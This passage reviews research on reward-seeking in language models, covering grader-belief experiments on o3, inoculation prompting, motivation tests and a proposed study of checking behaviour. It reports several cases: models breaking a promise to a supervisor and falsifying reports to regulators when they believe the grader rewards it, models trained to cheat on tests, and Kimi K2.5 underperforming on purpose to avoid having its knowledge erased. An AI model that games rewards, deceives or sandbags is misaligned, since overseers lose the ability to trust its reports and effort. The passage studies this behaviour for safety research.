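Højmark and colleagues tested reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. If they had stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have recognized the test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the model could not copy the behavior.

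The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader wanted double quotation marks in code and users wanted single ones, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in how often the copies used double quotes shows whether the model favors the grader or users. Teaching a model only that the grader likes double quotes would not have been enough, because a model that started using them might have concluded that users like them too.

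The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The tests used three features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Covering every combination took 36 trained copies of each version. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

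The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
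|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. When it believed that the grader valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it was not simply more dishonest. Before either copy read the documents, the late version already broke the promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so most of its gap came from becoming honest when honesty seemed likely to be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

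To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. For one style feature, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly. They also trained models to each please one party, and the method usually identified which one. However, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

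This is strong evidence that the late version of o3 used its beliefs about the grader in at least some coding tasks, but weaker evidence about everyday use. The increase was smaller and less consistent on a set of realistic programming exercises than on short problems and the promise task. OpenAI also trained o3 further before releasing it, and the released version exploited the hints in the toy environment less often than the late version did.

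More importantly for whether a rewarded behavior persists, the documents changed the grader's preferences but didn't remove the grader. A model that follows the grader over the user when the two conflict might still check its work when nobody is grading, because only the user's wishes would remain. The style features were also deliberately neutral. The one most like an investment was adding code to handle possible errors, but the researchers presented this as a matter of taste, so the results can't show whether a model would give up a useful precaution.

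*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* comes closer to testing beliefs about whether a grader is present. Its researchers adjusted the internal activity of the model Qwen3.6-27B to match prompts that promised automatic grading instead of judgment by a person. This changed how often the model told falsehoods, chose violent actions and exploited flaws in scoring. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this, and the adjustment may have altered more than one belief. Both kinds of prompt also involved someone or something judging the answer.

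### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Models now train on many kinds of task, and *Physics of RL* suggests that this variety may itself encourage reward-seeking. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start.

In an invented example, a model can succeed at each type of task either with a habit that suits only that type or by working out what the grader wants (reward-seeking). At the start, each habit is 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking. Each of 1,000 training rounds strengthens reward-seeking by 1%, but it strengthens by 1% only the habit for that round's type of task.

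| Types of task | Rounds that strengthen each habit | Share of reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 500 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 89% |

With one type of task, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays far ahead. With ten types, each habit gets only a tenth of the practice, while reward-seeking is strengthened in every round. The example makes reward-seeking grow too easily, because it assumes that training strengthens a strategy even when the model rarely uses it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help test such arguments on real models.

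Varied tasks could also help a disposition spread. If checking raises accuracy in nearly every type of task, the model practices it in every round too. The argument therefore applies to any strategy that works widely, including checking. Checking is less certain to succeed where it takes time and the reward favors speed, because a model with a fixed habit of checking can't adapt to those conditions as a reward-seeking model can.

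In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the rise seen in o3. Yet *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Noticing a test and acting on it may therefore develop separately. Olmo's less varied training could explain why it did not become reward-seeking, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell.

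### Training that supplies another reason

Inoculation prompting is a technique for keeping a model from learning a behavior that its training data or rewards encourage. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the behavior, then remove it afterwards. The model then shows less of the behavior than if it had trained without the instruction.

In a 2025 experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, it still wrote in capitals after that statement was removed, but it went back to English. MacDiarmid and colleagues used the same technique in reinforcement learning that year. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented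 the wider misbehavior, although it still cheated.

This could work when a model is trained on examples, because training pushes the model toward a behavior in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that behavior. If the instruction raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the push is one-ninth as strong and training changes the weights less.

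In the simple form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the push is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases, so the instruction must work in another way, perhaps by tying the behavior to the instruction. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes this as crediting the behavior to a decoy motive, so that training strengthens obedience to the instruction without strengthening the harmful motive. Puria also doubts that this always works as intended, since training might still strengthen reward-seeking, but only in settings that resemble the training.

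Højmark and colleagues call the technique a partial remedy. The follow-up list of open problems suggests the technique could slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. An instruction that drew attention to a conflict between the reward and the developers' wishes might even make the problem worse if the model had not already noticed the conflict.

An AI model behaving differently when it believes no reward is at stake resembles overjustification, in which a person infers "I did it for the money". In both cases, an outside reason is present during the behavior, and the behavior declines when that reason goes away.

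The nursery-school children who were promised an award later drew less than children who had never been offered one, whereas an inoculated model shows less of a behavior than a model trained without the instruction. Inoculation limits what the model acquires and needn't take away anything it had before. The children's outside reason for drawing was the reward, but inoculation keeps the reward the same and changes only the instruction. The model also doesn't have to conclude anything about what it likes, because adjusting its weights is enough to produce the effect.

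The technique suggests that desirable behavior could also come to depend on an instruction. If every training prompt says "check your work" and the developer rewards checking, the model may learn to check only when told to. This would be similar to how the models kept calling on skills because their training had left the hints in. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving the instruction out of some training prompts.

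### Tests of motivation in language models

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) borrowed from psychology in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asking five models, all now old, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the question, and the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. Higher ratings also correlated with better work (0.33 to 0.41, depending on how the researchers asked).

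The researchers then added a sentence to some of the prompts. A sentence offering a $1,000 reward for completing the task raised the ratings and made the models more likely to choose that task over another, but sentences meant to motivate the models did not consistently improve their work. Another sentence said the task was probably too difficult and there was no point in trying hard. After reading it, the models avoided the task when they had a choice, and wrote less and did worse when they had to do it.

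So a few words about what is at stake can reduce a model's effort while its weights stay the same. This doesn't establish that the model is seeking reward. Models learn from human writing, in which people work for money and give up on hopeless tasks, and they can reproduce that pattern without aiming for any reward. The discouraging sentence also comes close to an instruction not to try. A cleaner test would be to tell the model only that nobody will score the answer. The offer of $1,000 was either present or absent, so the experiment also can't show whether a model does less after an offer ends than if there had never been one.

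### The missing experiment on checking and exploring

None of these studies rewarded a model for checking or exploring and then measured whether it stopped when it believed nobody was grading. Such an experiment would need a control model with similar training but no reward for checking. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows how to build one. Two copies of a small model trained on the same answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on the answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. The same design could be used to reward one copy for checking and give the other the same number of rewards at random.

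The researchers would then freeze the weights and use invented documents to teach some versions of each copy that a certain kind of task is always graded, and other versions that it is never graded. All the versions would do the same tasks, in which checking takes time but prevents errors that matter to the user. The table gives invented results for how often each copy checks its work.

| Result | Bonus copy, graded | Bonus copy, ungraded | Control, either way | Retained share |
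|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly disposition | 60% | 58% | 20% | 95% |
| Mostly reward-seeking | 60% | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| Below the control | 60% | 10% | 20% | −25% |

The last row would be the counterpart of crowding out. Separate tests could measure exploring or looking up information instead of checking, as these behaviors may not change in the same way.

The graded and ungraded tasks would have to be equally long. One reader of nostalgebraist's post noted that graded training tasks often run for a long time without supervision, whereas everyday users check in frequently, so an apparent effect of grading could be an effect of oversight. The researchers would also have to check what the models had learned from the documents. When Højmark and colleagues tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that scoring too high on a test would lead its developers to erase some of its knowledge, the model sometimes concluded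 that they had already erased it, and did badly on purpose.
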